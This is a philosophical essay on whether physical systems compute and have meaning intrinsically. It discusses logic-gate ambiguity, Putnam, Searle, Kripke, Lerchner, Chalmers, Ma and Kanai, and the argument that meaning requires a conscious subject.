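A logic gate is a small circuit that produces an output voltage from its input voltages. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) describes a two-input gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are at 5 volts and 0 volts otherwise. Engineers usually let the high voltage stand for 1, or "true", and the low voltage for 0, or "false", but they could equally well do the opposite.

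| Input voltages → output | If 5 V means 1 | If 0 V means 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 V, 0 V → 0 V | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 0 V, 5 V → 0 V | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5 V, 0 V → 0 V | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 5 V, 5 V → 5 V | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The middle column is the truth table for AND, where the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. The right-hand column describes the same, unchanged circuit, but it is the truth table for OR, where the output is 1 if at least one input is 1.

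As descriptions of the circuit, the two columns don't conflict. "The output is high if both inputs are high, and otherwise low" means the same as "the output is low if at least one input is low, and otherwise high". They conflict only when 1 stands for something. Suppose each input comes from a smoke detector and 1 means smoke. If the detectors send 5 volts when they sense smoke, the gate reports smoke only when both of them do. If they send 0 volts for smoke, one detector is enough. Someone examining only the gate couldn't tell which kind of detector it was for.

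The gate's structure limits which functions it can be interpreted as computing. If we choose separately for each of the three wires which voltage means 1, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, and each gives a different function. There are sixteen possible functions of two inputs, so the structure rules out half of them. One of those ruled out is "exactly one input is 1", because that function gives each output in two rows of its table, while the gate always has one row that differs from the other three. Bishop and Nasuto accept that more complex circuits fit fewer functions, but think that what a circuit computes always depends partly on which voltage counts as "true".

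### Stones and walls

Hilary Putnam, who had done more than anyone to establish functionalism, turned against it in 1988. An appendix to his *Representation and Reality* contains a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, as Shagrir explains in *Computation Implementation Cognition*. A finite automaton is a device with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, like the drinks machine with its states S1 and S2. An open system is one that outside forces can affect, such as a stone.

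A simple example of the proof uses an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, and a stone warming in the sun. At the end of four successive minutes, the stone is at 15.1, 15.2, 15.3 and 15.4 degrees. If we define "state A" as being at 15.1 or 15.3 degrees and "state B" as being at 15.2 or 15.4, the stone goes through A, B, A and B, as the automaton does. The same method works for a longer run or an automaton with more states. Putnam thought it would always work, because a stone exposed to changing forces never returns to exactly the same total physical state, so no physical state has to stand for both A and B.

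This proof does not make a stone a drinks machine, because a stone doesn't take coins or give change. But Putnam argued that anything with the right inputs and outputs would also have every inner organisation that could produce them. A machine that looked up its replies in an enormous list would then have the same organisation as a person who gave the same replies by thinking. Functionalists had differed from behaviourists in what they said about inner states, and Putnam concluded, in a passage that Bishop and Nasuto quote, that functionalism "would imply behaviourism".

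Searle made a similar claim that a wall was running WordStar, a 1980s word processor. He reasoned that with so many molecules moving in the wall, some pattern was bound to match the program's steps. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Searle's Argument* gives his first premise as the claim that if many different things can run a program, anything can. That kind of premise is false in general, since hearts and machines made of steel or plastic can all be pumps, but a wall isn't one.

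Searle's main argument, that physical properties alone don't make anything a symbol, doesn't depend on the wall example. He made it in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* and again in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he allowed that a stricter definition of computation might exclude walls. A letter A in chalk and one on a screen are the same letter only because people read them that way, not because of anything physical they share. In The New York Review of Books he wrote that the Chinese Room had shown that meaning is not intrinsic to syntax, and that he was now claiming that "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". If he is right, nobody could discover that the brain is a computer, any more than a chemist could discover that a piece of paper is money. His readers often miss that he left open whether someone could give a clear sense to the question whether brains are intrinsically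 computers, and claimed only that nobody had.

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke asked a related question about rules in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He invented a function called quus:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and otherwise 5.

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57, so every sum she has done fits both plus and quus. She now adds 68 and 57 and gets 125. Kripke asked what fact about her makes 125, rather than 5, the answer required by what she meant by "plus" all along.

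Comparing her to an adding machine doesn't establish that she is adding, because the same question arises about the machine. A calculator can handle only so many digits, so everything it will ever do fits both addition and some function that differs from addition beyond that limit. Calculators also break down. One that shows 5 for 68 + 57 could be a broken adding machine or a working quus machine, and Kripke thought that only the designer's intentions make it the former.

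Inspecting a mechanical calculator's parts can rule out quus, but not every alternative to addition. The calculator adds column by column, and similar gears carry a ten from each column to the next. To compute quus, it would need an extra part that detected numbers of 57 or more, so if it has no such part, it is not computing quus. But a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long for the machine would need no extra part, so inspection can't rule it out. Addition is the simplest rule that fits all the columns, but Kripke held that simplicity can only help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, and he was asking what the fact was.

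In "Immaterial Aspects of Thought" (1992), the philosopher James Ross used considerations like these to argue that some thinking is not physical:

1. When people add or draw a valid inference, they are definitely doing that, and not something else that would have given the same results so far.
2. No physical process is definite in this way, since it always fits more than one function.
3. So such thinking is not a purely physical process.

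Ross thought that nobody could consistently reject the first premise, because an argument against it would have to be a definite, valid inference. This resembles Malcolm's claim that nobody can assert mechanism, and it has a similar weakness. A woman who rejects 5 as the answer to 68 + 57 is not following the rule for quus. If her rule were indefinite only for numbers too long for anyone to write down, that would not affect the inferences she actually draws.

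Even if we grant both premises, it is hard to see how an immaterial mind would help. Kripke raised his question about the woman before he raised it about calculators, and no image or feeling she had when she learned to add covers every possible sum. He considered the suggestion that to mean addition is to be in a state unlike any other, but thought this left the state completely mysterious. Ross still needs to explain how thought can be definite, and calling it immaterial doesn't explain that.

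### The abstraction fallacy

Lerchner (2026) revives the argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* to claim that no program could make a machine conscious. The fallacy in the title is mistaking a description of a physical process for something the process itself contains. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind but writes in his own name.

Lerchner starts from the usual definition of implementing a computation. A physical system that goes from state p to state p′ implements a computation that goes from A to A′ if there is a mapping f such that f(p) = A and f(p′) = A′. For the logic gate, f includes the choice of which voltage means 1. He holds that A is a concept, that concepts exist only in living, experiencing agents, and that f is an association in the mind of such an agent, which he calls a mapmaker.

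Lerchner argues that physics makes a transistor settle at a stable voltage, but it takes a mapmaker to treat a range of voltages as one symbol, a step he calls alphabetisation. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit, but it makes no difference to the computation if the mapmaker counts both voltages as the same symbol. He gives the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. Depending on the key used to interpret it, the series can be a melody, the same melody played backwards, or a stream of share prices.

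Functionalists suppose that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness. Lerchner argues instead that physics gives rise to consciousness, that conscious agents form concepts, and that only then can they assign symbols to those concepts and compute. If every computation presupposes a conscious mapmaker, computation did not produce the first mapmaker.

Lerchner also argues from causes. A logic gate switches because a voltage has crossed a threshold, not because something hurts, and it would switch in the same way if its symbols referred to nothing. But a neuron also fires when a voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that experience in a living brain is itself a physical process with physical effects. That may be so, but he needs a reason other than the voltages for thinking that the brain's physics includes experience and the chip's does not. His argument has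 the same form as Kim's exclusion argument and proves too much in the same way.

Lerchner expects people to suggest putting the computer in a robot, as they did to Searle. He replies that sensors turn heat or light into voltages, a converter turns the voltages into numbers, and the robot's controller only handles the numbers. Connecting a weather model to live instruments does not make it weather. He does concede that a robot's connections to the world can solve part of the problem of how its symbols refer to things, which is a large concession for anyone asking whether a machine's states are about anything. But he thinks those connections can't supply experience.

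Bishop and Nasuto trace Lerchner's ideas through half a century of earlier work and back to Alfred Korzybski's 1933 remark that a map is not the territory. They use an example of Bishop's in which a chess program controls a strip of coloured lamps in an art installation. The program runs as it would in a game, but each piece on the board now sets the colour of a lamp. They conclude that there is no fact about what the program is doing apart from what people use it for. They also extend Lerchner's argument by arguing against newer accounts of computation that he mentions only briefly, and by proposing that metabolism supplies the meaning that computation lacks.

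### What the stone would have done

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied to Putnam that passing through a matching series of states is not enough for a system to run a program. The system must also be one that would have followed the program's rules if things had gone differently. The warming stone fails this test. If a cloud had covered the sun after the third minute, the stone might have cooled from 15.3 to 15.1 degrees, and A would have followed A.

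Chalmers saw that this is not quite enough. If the stone contained a reliable clock, its states would follow one another in order whatever the clouds did. If it also had a dial that could start the series at different points, it could still match any automaton that takes no inputs. So he also required the states to have structure. Suppose an automaton's state consists of ten elements, each of which can be 0 or 1, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. Very few systems implement such an automaton by accident, because doing so takes ten separate parts, each responding to the others as the rules require for every combination, including the ones that never come up.

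The two demands are a good answer to Putnam, and they also defeat Searle's example of the wall. They are less effective against the example of the gate. Anyone can try all four pairs of voltages and confirm that the gate would behave as an AND gate should, but each test also confirms that it would behave as an OR gate should if 0 volts means 1.

Shagrir asks whether Chalmers or anyone else can exclude systems that implement more than one automaton at once. A slightly different gate, with low, medium and high voltages, illustrates the difficulty. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If 1 stands for high and 0 for the other two, the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it is an AND gate. If 0 stands for low and 1 for the other two, the output is 1 if either input is, so it is an OR gate. In both readings, 1 stands for higher voltages than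 0 does. The readings differ only in whether medium is grouped with low or with high, and all the right counterfactuals hold in both.

The three-voltage gate need not trouble a functionalist who thinks that a mind depends on a pattern of causes. They can say that the gate has one such pattern, which we can describe in more or less detail. But the gate raises a problem if the functionalist identifies a mental state with the state of one particular automaton, because the same brain might then implement two automata and have two minds.

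Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, attacks Chalmers's first demand. He argues that over a limited period any open system goes through the same series of states as a program running on a given input, which is a weaker result than Putnam's. If going through those states were enough to make a robot conscious, he thinks, every stone would have the same consciousness. To avoid this, Chalmers has to say that it matters what the robot would have done with a different input. But the robot did not get a different input, and it is odd to think that its present experience depends on circuits that were never used.

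This is a serious point about experience, but it has much less force against goals, because whether a system has a goal depends largely on what it would do in other circumstances. A torpedo in an empty sea would follow the same course if we disconnected its rudder, but it would no longer be seeking ships.

### Grouping voltages without naming them

Lerchner said that only a mapmaker can treat 2.0 and 2.1 volts as the same. But the next transistor in the circuit may respond to both in the same way, in which case the circuit treats them as the same whether or not anyone observes it. This is the basic idea of Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account of computation. On his view, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process digits according to rules. Digits are classes of physical states, and the mechanism's parts respond differently to different classes. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic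 Computational Functionalism*, point out that the names "0" and "1" are arbitrary on this account but the grouping of states is not.

This makes real progress with the three-voltage gate. If the next component switches on only at the high voltage, medium and low count as the same digit, and the gate is working as an AND gate. If the next component also switches on at medium, the gate is working as an OR gate. For the ordinary gate, the rest of the circuit can show that 5 volts and 0 volts are different digits, but not which of them is 1.

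Lerchner had anticipated the mechanistic reply. He says a digit is a cut the mapmaker makes, not a kind of thing we find in the mechanism, and he offers the melody as proof. But the three keys only assign different notes or prices to the voltages. They don't change which voltages there are or what any of them would cause. The example is good evidence that we choose the names for the voltages, but it isn't evidence about how they are grouped.

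Ma and Kanai build this distinction into a general position. They accept that consciousness can't depend on how an observer labels a system, and propose two conditions that any computational property must meet if it is to have a chance of being relevant to consciousness:

- **Intrinsic instantiation.** The property must survive any renaming of the system's states that leaves its dynamics alone. A triangle keeps its angles if we swap the x-axis and the y-axis, and the property must be like that.
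- **Causal organisation.** The system must have several variables that constrain one another, and it must respond in characteristic ways when someone intervenes on them.

They then separate three choices in describing a system. The first, naming its states, is arbitrary. The second, deciding where the system ends, which variables to measure and which interventions to allow, depends on a theory, but the theory can be wrong. The third is how finely to describe the system. They think the system's own responses can settle this once the second choice has been made. For example, one measure selects the level of detail at which interventions are most informative about what the system will do next.

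The first two choices differ in that a name can't be mistaken. Someone who calls 5 volts "0" will make the same predictions as everyone else, but someone who draws the boundary of a circuit in the wrong place will predict effects that don't occur. This distinction is the most useful part of the proposal, and it answers Lerchner's claim that identifying any physical state as a "readout" already involves giving it a symbol.

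By the first condition, being an AND gate is not an intrinsic property of our gate, since swapping the labels removes it. But under all eight readings, one of the gate's four pairs of inputs gives a different output from the other three, so that property is intrinsic. The gate probably fails the second condition, because its inputs determine its output and the output has no effect on the inputs. Engineers can change this by connecting two gates so that the output of each feeds the other, as in circuits that store one bit. The pair is then in one of two states, but nothing in the circuit determines whether that state means yes or no.

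Ma and Kanai also apply their conditions to the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip's bending in response to cold does not depend on any label, and it reacts in a regular way when warmed. But it fails the conditions because, at the level of detail that interests us, it has only one variable, so nothing in it constrains anything else. A list of the right replies to every question also fails, because interfering with its entries does not reveal an organisation like that of the system it copies.

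The position has limits that Ma and Kanai mostly acknowledge. The system does not determine its own boundary. Different measures may favour different levels of detail, and choosing between them requires a theory of consciousness. The two conditions are also necessary but not sufficient. A small network of artificial neurons that settles into stored patterns meets both, but Ma and Kanai don't consider it a plausible candidate for consciousness.

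Bishop and Nasuto have two replies to Kanai, whose slogan is "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." One is that "the right causal organisation" describes a type, which many systems could share. Types are abstract, so in their view someone still has to decide which systems belong to the type. But a planet and an orange are both round, and they were round before anyone classified them. If this reply worked, it would also count against metabolism, since "self-maintaining metabolic organisation" describes a type that includes many kinds of bacteria. Bishop and Nasuto try to avoid this by claiming only that each instance of consciousness is identical to some physical process. But to find out whether a new system is conscious, they would still have to say what makes a process the relevant kind.

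Their other reply is that two systems might share all their causal organisation and differ in whether anything is at stake for them. That may be true, but it has nothing to do with observers. The reply concerns which physical facts matter, and so assumes that some do.

### Surroundings, history and metabolism

The fourth step of the original argument goes from the claim that meaning comes from outside the structure to the claim that it comes from someone who interprets the structure. But the smoke detectors are also outside the gate. If they send 5 volts when there is smoke, a high voltage on the gate's wires correlates with smoke, and would still do so if everyone in the building forgot what the wires were for. The meaning might still come from the people who installed the equipment, but nobody installed the receptors that connect a bacterium's swimming to the sugar around it.

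A history of selection is outside the present structure too. Extending the argument to histories requires showing that they also fit several interpretations equally well, as Fodor tried to do with the frog's signal. The gate example does not show this, but Bishop and Nasuto try to. Marcin Miłkowski, another defender of mechanistic computation, thinks natural selection can determine what an evolved mechanism computes. Bishop and Nasuto reply that selection favours a mechanism for its effects but does not determine what it computes. Suppose a nerve cell in a fish fires only when both eyes detect a shadow, and the fish then flees. Selection can explain why the fish flees when it does, but not why we should call this an AND for firing rather than an OR for staying silent.

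This is right about AND and OR, and a teleosemanticist can accept it. The theory is about what a nerve cell's firing is supposed to correspond to, perhaps a predator, and that is the same whether we describe the cell as computing AND or OR. In the same passage, Bishop and Nasuto allow that we may be able to describe what an evolved mechanism contributes to survival without relying on any interpreter.

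Bishop and Nasuto think, much as Jonas did, that metabolism gives an organism a stake in events, and that this gives its states meaning of their own. They cite an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues used living rat neurons, grown on a grid of electrodes, to steer a small robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back, but the researchers saw no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto take this as evidence that living tissue is not enough without the metabolism of a whole animal. The evidence is weak, because almost any theory would predict the same result for a culture with far fewer neurons than a rat and none of the structure of a rat's brain.

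The step from metabolism to meaning relies on Mark Bickhard's view that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system and incorrect if it doesn't. This makes error possible without an interpreter, but it misclassifies some representations. A climber may correctly believe that the summit is an hour away, set off for it and die in a storm. Bickhard's view would count her true belief as incorrect because acting on it didn't help to maintain her.

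Bishop and Nasuto also appeal to the biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that organisms are not mechanisms. He defined a mechanism as a system whose organisation comes from outside, whereas an organism's parts produce and repair one another. Under the definition used here, a system is a mechanism if its parts, their arrangement and causes explain what it does, so a bacterium could be both a mechanism and an organism in Rosen's sense. Rosen's student Aloisius Louie gave a mathematical proof that a system either has the closed organisation of an organism or lacks it, with nothing in between. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that no gradual addition of parts could turn a machine into such a system. But gradual additions can produce an all-or-nothing property. For example, people can join a line one at a time, and the line becomes a ring when the last person takes the first one's hand.

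The best-known critics of computation don't accept that physical things have no meaning of their own. Searle thought that brains have it and that other materials might. Lerchner says that a synthetic system could be conscious if it had the right physical constitution, and Bishop and Nasuto agree. Ross is the exception, because his conclusion covers every physical process, including those in a brain. Anyone who accepts that conclusion has to say that people are not wholly mechanisms, a much larger claim than that a gate has two truth tables.

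The others disagree with functionalists about which physical facts matter. Lerchner observes that a chip that simulates photosynthesis makes no sugar. Ma and Kanai reply that making sugar obviously requires the chemistry, whereas it is an open question whether consciousness does. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) describes this as a question about the critical level of description. Many physical states can realise the same step of an algorithm, and many algorithms can compute the same function, so we must know which of these levels a property belongs to before we can tell whether a simulation has it. Searle and Lerchner place consciousness at the physical level, but the ambiguity of the gate is not a reason to do so.

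Lerchner's reason is a separate claim about what it takes to have a concept. Learning algorithms can sort pictures by colour without anyone telling them which are red. Lerchner denies that such an algorithm has the concept of red, however well it sorts, because it has no experience of red to hold the group together. This claim would be no more or less plausible if every circuit had exactly one interpretation.

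## The argument that meaning needs a subject

Lerchner's complaint about the algorithm that sorts pictures by colour is that nothing looks red to it, or looks any way at all. Many people have this doubt about machines in general, and it rests on an argument with two premises:

1. Whatever has meaning has it for someone.
2. Being someone is not a fact about a thing's structure or the causal roles of its states.
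3. So no description of structure and causal roles supplies anyone for whom things could have meaning.

"For someone" can describe several relations. A Finnish road sign has meaning for drivers who can read it. The sight of a laptop presents it to the person looking. A girl's illness matters to her father. The claim that meaning is always for someone is more plausible in some of these cases than in others.

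### What matters to an agent

Charles Taylor, the critic of behaviourism, defended the claim about mattering in his 1985 essay *The Concept of a Person*. He argued that a person has a sense of self and a notion of past and future, holds values, makes choices and can adopt life-plans. All this requires a point of view of one's own, so that the plans and choices originate with the person. He sums this up by saying that a person can be addressed and can reply. An automated switchboard also answers callers, but it does so without a point of view.

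Taylor thought that things matter to agents, including animals, in a way that they don't matter to machines. (Haugeland similarly remarked that computers don't give a damn.) A computer may be calculating a payroll, but only because a firm uses it for that. If someone ran the same program tomorrow to calculate π, the computer would be calculating π. By contrast, a cat stalking a bird is doing so whatever use anyone has for the cat.

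The payroll example shows that some machines have only their users' purposes, but something with a user can also have purposes of its own. A farmer may keep a cat to protect the grain, and the cat still wants the mouse. To exclude all machines, Taylor needs a reason other than their having users why none could have purposes of its own.

It is hard to deny that whatever matters in this sense matters to someone. G. E. Moore held in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody saw either, but he was talking about what is good, and being beautiful would not matter to either world. It is much less obvious that whatever is *about* something must be about it for someone.

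### The regress of interpreters

Suppose a brain state is about rain only because someone inside the head reads it as a report of rain. This inner reader has to understand the report, so she must have states of her own that are about rain. Those states would need another reader, and so on without end. Philosophers call these inner readers homunculi, and Dennett has long warned against them.

Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, uses the same regress to support the claim that meaning needs a subject, developing an argument by Colin McGinn. A woman says she is flying to the capital of Georgia and boards a plane to Atlanta. We take her to believe that Atlanta is the capital, although she isn't consciously thinking so. Perhaps this unconscious belief has its content only because we interpret her behaviour that way. But if our interpretation is unconscious too,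 it needs its own interpreter. The chain has to end in a state that has meaning without anyone interpreting it, and McGinn thinks only conscious states are like that.

McGinn holds that conscious content is directed at something and also presents that thing to a subject, as a woman's experience of a laptop presents the laptop to her. Kriegel, in *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, suggests that this second feature is the difference between "x represents y" and "x represents y to z". Tree rings can represent a tree's age to a botanist only because the botanist has a separate thought about the rings, whereas the woman's experience presents the laptop to her without a separate thought about the experience.

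David Rosenthal's theory of consciousness is a problem for this answer. He holds that a state is conscious if its owner has another state about it, and that this other state is usually unconscious. If he is right, the laptop's presence to the woman depends on an unconscious state about her experience, so consciousness depends on aboutness rather than the reverse. Kriegel replies that people accept Rosenthal's slogan, "conscious states are states we are conscious of", because they assume that being conscious of something is itself a conscious state. But Rosenthal means that we are usually *unconsciously* conscious of them, which sounds much odder. Kriegel's reply makes the slogan less appealing but doesn't show that the theory is false.

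The regress shows only that some meaning must come from something other than interpretation. Millikan's theory ends the regress without mentioning consciousness. It says that a signal in a frog's brain needs a consumer, something that uses the signal, and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue can be one. Kriegel accepts that in a sense the signal then represents something *to* the consumer, but gives two reasons to doubt that McGinn meant this. The consumer can be a small part of an animal, whereas an experience is for the whole person. And the ability to use a signal is a standing one, whereas an experience presents something to the person at a particular moment.

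These are good reasons to deny that the tongue mechanism is a subject, but Millikan doesn't need it to be one. She can say that every signal needs a user and that subjects are only one kind of user. If her theory is right, a state can be about something for a mechanism even when it isn't about that thing for any subject.

### Aboutness grounded in experience

Some philosophers think causes and functions could never make a state be about anything. Philip Woodward says causal relations cannot do this on their own, and calls this the "Real Problem" with theories that rely on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) describes the main alternative, on which all aboutness comes directly or indirectly from experience.

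Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for such a view in 2002. When someone sees a red pen on a table, the red looks like a property of the pen, and the pen seems to be at a certain place in the room. It is hard to imagine having this exact experience without it seeming that something red is there. Charles Siewert had argued in 1998 that such an experience is accurate or inaccurate simply because of how things look. If there is no pen, the experience is inaccurate even if nobody has interpreted it.

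Horgan and Tienson think there is also something it is like to have a particular thought. Someone can read "Visiting relatives can be boring" first as a remark about going to see relatives and then as one about relatives who come to stay. The same words run through her head both times, but Horgan and Tienson think her experience changes. Galen Strawson makes a similar point about two people listening to the news in French, only one of whom understands it.

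Robert Wilson tried an experiment of this kind on himself. He thought that George Bush was president, and images and sounds from a speech on CNN came with the thought. After a short break he had the same thought again, but nothing about the experience was distinctly Bush-like. A defender of the view that experience fixes content can say that several different experiences might produce the same content. That is consistent, but it makes the view harder to establish by introspection.

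Another argument begins with Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. Nothing physical seems to make a person's thoughts about rabbits be about rabbits rather than undetached rabbit parts. If our thoughts nevertheless have definite contents, something else must settle them, and supposedly experience does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this reasoning leads to dualism. If all the physical facts leave content open and experience settles it, the physical facts can't settle what anyone experiences. It is also doubtful that experience could settle content, since a rabbit and a collection of undetached rabbit parts look exactly the same.

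### Unconscious beliefs and early vision

A woman who is fast asleep still believes that Atlanta is the capital of Georgia. While she is awake, her visual system goes through many states that never become conscious, such as those that detect edges before she sees any object. Philosophers who ground aboutness in experience disagree about both cases.

| Theorist | Is a sleeper's belief about anything? | Is a state in early vision about anything? |
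|---|---|---|
| Angela Mendelovici | Not strictly speaking | No, unless it is an experience of which the person is unaware |
| Searle | Yes, because it could become conscious | No, because it could not |
| Kriegel | Yes, if an ideal interpreter would attribute it | Yes, on the same condition |
| Horgan and Tienson | Yes, through its connections with conscious states | Yes, in at least some cases |

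Searle called his version the connection principle. It holds that an unconscious state can have original intentionality only if it could become conscious. His argument concerns the way in which people think of things. Someone may believe that the evening star is beautiful without believing that the morning star is, although both are the planet Venus. The reasoning, which Kriegel reconstructs in more detail, is roughly this:

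1. An unconscious belief can be about Venus as the evening star and not as the morning star.
2. An unconscious belief is only a state of nerve cells, and nothing about nerve cells settles under which description it is about Venus.
3. The only thing that could settle this is how the person would think of Venus if the belief became conscious.
4. So the belief must be one that could become conscious.

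Kriegel suggests that a state "could" become conscious, in the relevant sense, if the laws of psychology allow it. The sleeper's belief passes this test because she may wake up and think about Atlanta. Being possible in just any sense isn't enough. Perhaps an amoeba could have been conscious if the world had been very different, but we learn nothing about its actual states from that.

Kriegel then presents Searle with a dilemma. Suppose the woman consciously thinks of Venus as the evening star. Something must make this a thought about the evening star. If that something is a natural relation between her brain and the world, an unconscious belief could stand in the same relation, so the belief would not need a connection with consciousness. If it isn't natural, Searle has to give up the idea that aboutness is part of the natural world. Kriegel thinks most philosophers would rather reject the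 connection principle.

Unconscious prejudice raises a different problem for the view that a person's beliefs depend only on which conscious thoughts he is disposed to have. A manager sincerely says that women are as capable as men, and thinks so whenever he considers the question, but he never promotes a woman. It is natural to say that he has unconscious sexist beliefs, but on this view he has none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this kind of objection to Christopher Peacocke.

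Mendelovici and Strawson avoid these difficulties by denying that standing beliefs are, strictly speaking, about anything. Sam Coleman's less drastic proposal is that a mental state can have the qualities we find in experience without being conscious. An unconscious belief might then be based on such qualities. But an unconscious quality is not present to anyone, so if such qualities are enough for aboutness, aboutness doesn't need a subject.

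In *Intentionality Without Consciousness*, Georges Rey rejects the connection altogether and argues that even thoughts about one's own thoughts can be unconscious. The disagreement is partly about what to call these states, since everyone accepts that states in early vision respond to edges and help people avoid the furniture. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether states like these count as mental. Kriegel considers a similar view of a fish that flees from a whale. On this view, the fish's brain state may carry information too crude to distinguish a whale from undetached whale parts, but that information is enough to explain why the fish flees.

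Intentions are harder to treat as a question of terminology. The writer still intends to finish her book while she is asleep, and her project lasted two years although she was often not thinking about it. On the strict view, her intention was not about the book for most of that time. That is a good reason to doubt that the strict sense of "about" is the right one for asking whether something has a project.

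### Is being someone a role?

Even if all meaning depends on experience, a machine might have experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that theories grounding aboutness in experience are, strictly speaking, compatible with functionalism. Meaning could come from consciousness, and consciousness could consist in playing a causal role. The subject argument therefore needs separate support for its second premise, that being someone is not a fact about structure or causal role.

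Leibniz gave a reason to believe this in 1714. He imagined a machine that thinks and perceives, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another but nothing that explained a perception. Chalmers's zombie, a modern counterpart, is a creature physically identical to a person, whose states play all the same causal roles, but which has no experience. If a zombie is possible, even a complete description of structure and roles leaves open whether there is a subject having experiences.

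A functionalist can answer that the visitor might be looking at a perception without recognising it. Someone inside a tower clock might see one wheel turning another without realising that the wheels were keeping time. The functionalist can add that being able to imagine a zombie doesn't show that one is possible, since people in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, although that is impossible. Defenders of the zombie argument think pain is different. Once we understand how H₂O flows, freezes and boils, we have no reason to ask whether it is really water, but it seems that someone could know everything about the causes and effects of a pain and still wonder whether it hurt. Functionalists say that this is only a fact about how we think of pain, and neither side has persuaded the other.

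A similar but weaker argument is that a complete description of the world would leave out being someone. The description would include a woman born in Lisbon in 1980, and if she had lost her memory, she might read it without realising that it was about her. She would then be uncertain which person she is, but not whether any of the people described exist. Similarly, a calendar doesn't show which day is today, and we don't infer that today is missing from it.

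The argument also assumes that every experience belongs to someone. Hume wrote in 1739 that when he looked into himself he always found some particular perception, such as heat or cold, and never a self that had it. *Explaining Subjective Character* describes Kenneth Williford's opposing view that whatever appears in experience "appears to someone or something". If "someone" means a self separate from all experiences, Hume's report raises doubt about whether people, as well as machines, have one. The argument is stronger if being someone only means having experiences.

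Mattering may depend on a narrower kind of experience, feelings that are pleasant or unpleasant. Psychologists call this quality valence. A burn matters to a baby because it feels bad, even though the baby has no plans for it to spoil. Valence would also explain the difference between a drought being bad for a tree and the tree minding it, which Jonas's appeal to metabolism left unexplained.

Some people with brain injuries develop pain asymbolia, in which they say that a pinprick hurts but don't seem to mind, and may even smile. So the unpleasantness of pain seems to be separable from the rest of the sensation. Functionalists can explain unpleasantness as the role a feeling plays in making its owner try to end it, distracting her from other aims and teaching her to avoid its cause. Patients with asymbolia lack many of these reactions, which fits this account. But they could also lack them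 if unpleasantness were a felt quality that causes the reactions, so the condition doesn't settle whether unpleasantness is a role.

Valence may not be necessary for mattering either. Chalmers imagines conscious beings who have no pleasant or unpleasant feelings but still pursue intellectual and moral goals. He calls them Vulcans, after the people in *Star Trek*, and thinks it would be wrong to kill them. If a Vulcan's research could matter to it, then something could matter to a subject that feels neither pleasure nor displeasure.

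### Structure, physical things and artefacts

Even if the subject argument succeeds, people often draw a larger conclusion from it than it supports. It is easy to confuse three claims:

- A thing's structure does not entail that it is a subject.
- No physical thing can be a subject.
- No artefact can be a subject.

The zombie argument supports at most the claim that structure alone does not make something a subject. To conclude that no physical thing can be a subject, we would also have to assume that physical things are nothing more than their structure. We could hold that brains are subjects and artefacts are not, but only if we found a relevant difference between them.

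Brains are a good test of any version of the argument. Bishop and Nasuto use Ernst Cassirer's distinction between signals, which are physical events that produce effects, and symbols, which belong to the human world of meaning. Five volts on a wire is a signal, and they conclude that a robot's controller never uses symbols. But a nerve impulse is also a physical event that produces effects. If finding only signals in a robot shows that it isn't a subject, finding only signals in a brain shows that a person isn't one either. Either people are more than physical, as Leibniz believed, or something can be a subject even if a description of its signals doesn't mention one. Like Searle, Bishop and Nasuto accept that physical things can be subjects.

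| View | Does structure entail a subject? | Can a physical thing be a subject? | Can an artefact be a subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Yes, if it is the right structure | Yes | Yes |
| Searle's view | Not the structure of a program | Yes | Yes, with the right causal powers |
| Russellian monism | No | Yes | Left open |
| Dualism about souls | No | No | No, though a soul might be joined to one |

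(Alan Turing raised the dualist's last possibility in 1950, when he asked why God could not give a soul to a machine.)

Russellian monism is named after Bertrand Russell, who argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that physics describes the structure of matter but not its inner nature. Physics describes an electron's mass by how it resists acceleration, and its charge by how it attracts or repels other particles, but it doesn't describe what it is that resists and repels. Russellian monists suggest that this inner nature is a simple form of experience, or something that gives rise to experience when matter is arranged as it is in a brain.

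On this view, a creature could share a person's whole structure and have no experience, if the matter in it had a different inner nature, so structure doesn't entail a subject. But our brains have the right inner nature, and it belongs to the same matter that physics describes, so a physical thing can be a subject. Strawson, who denies that standing beliefs are about anything, holds a view of this kind. The view also offers an answer to Kim's exclusion argument, since experience would not compete with physical causes if it were their inner nature.

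The main difficulty is explaining how one subject arises from many parts. William James noted in 1890 that if twelve men each think of one word of a sentence, nobody thinks of the whole sentence. Similarly, billions of particles that each had a tiny experience might amount to billions of tiny subjects and no person. Russellian monists have proposed several answers, but none is widely accepted. Without an answer, they can't say whether a computer is a subject, because the electrons in a chip are the same as those in a brain and only their arrangement differs.

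The argument does not concern how a thing came to exist. Suppose engineers, rather than lightning, assembled the molecule-for-molecule replica of Davidson. He would be an artefact, but he would have Davidson's metabolism. If a dentist drilled into his tooth, it would be very hard to believe that he felt nothing merely because somebody had made him.
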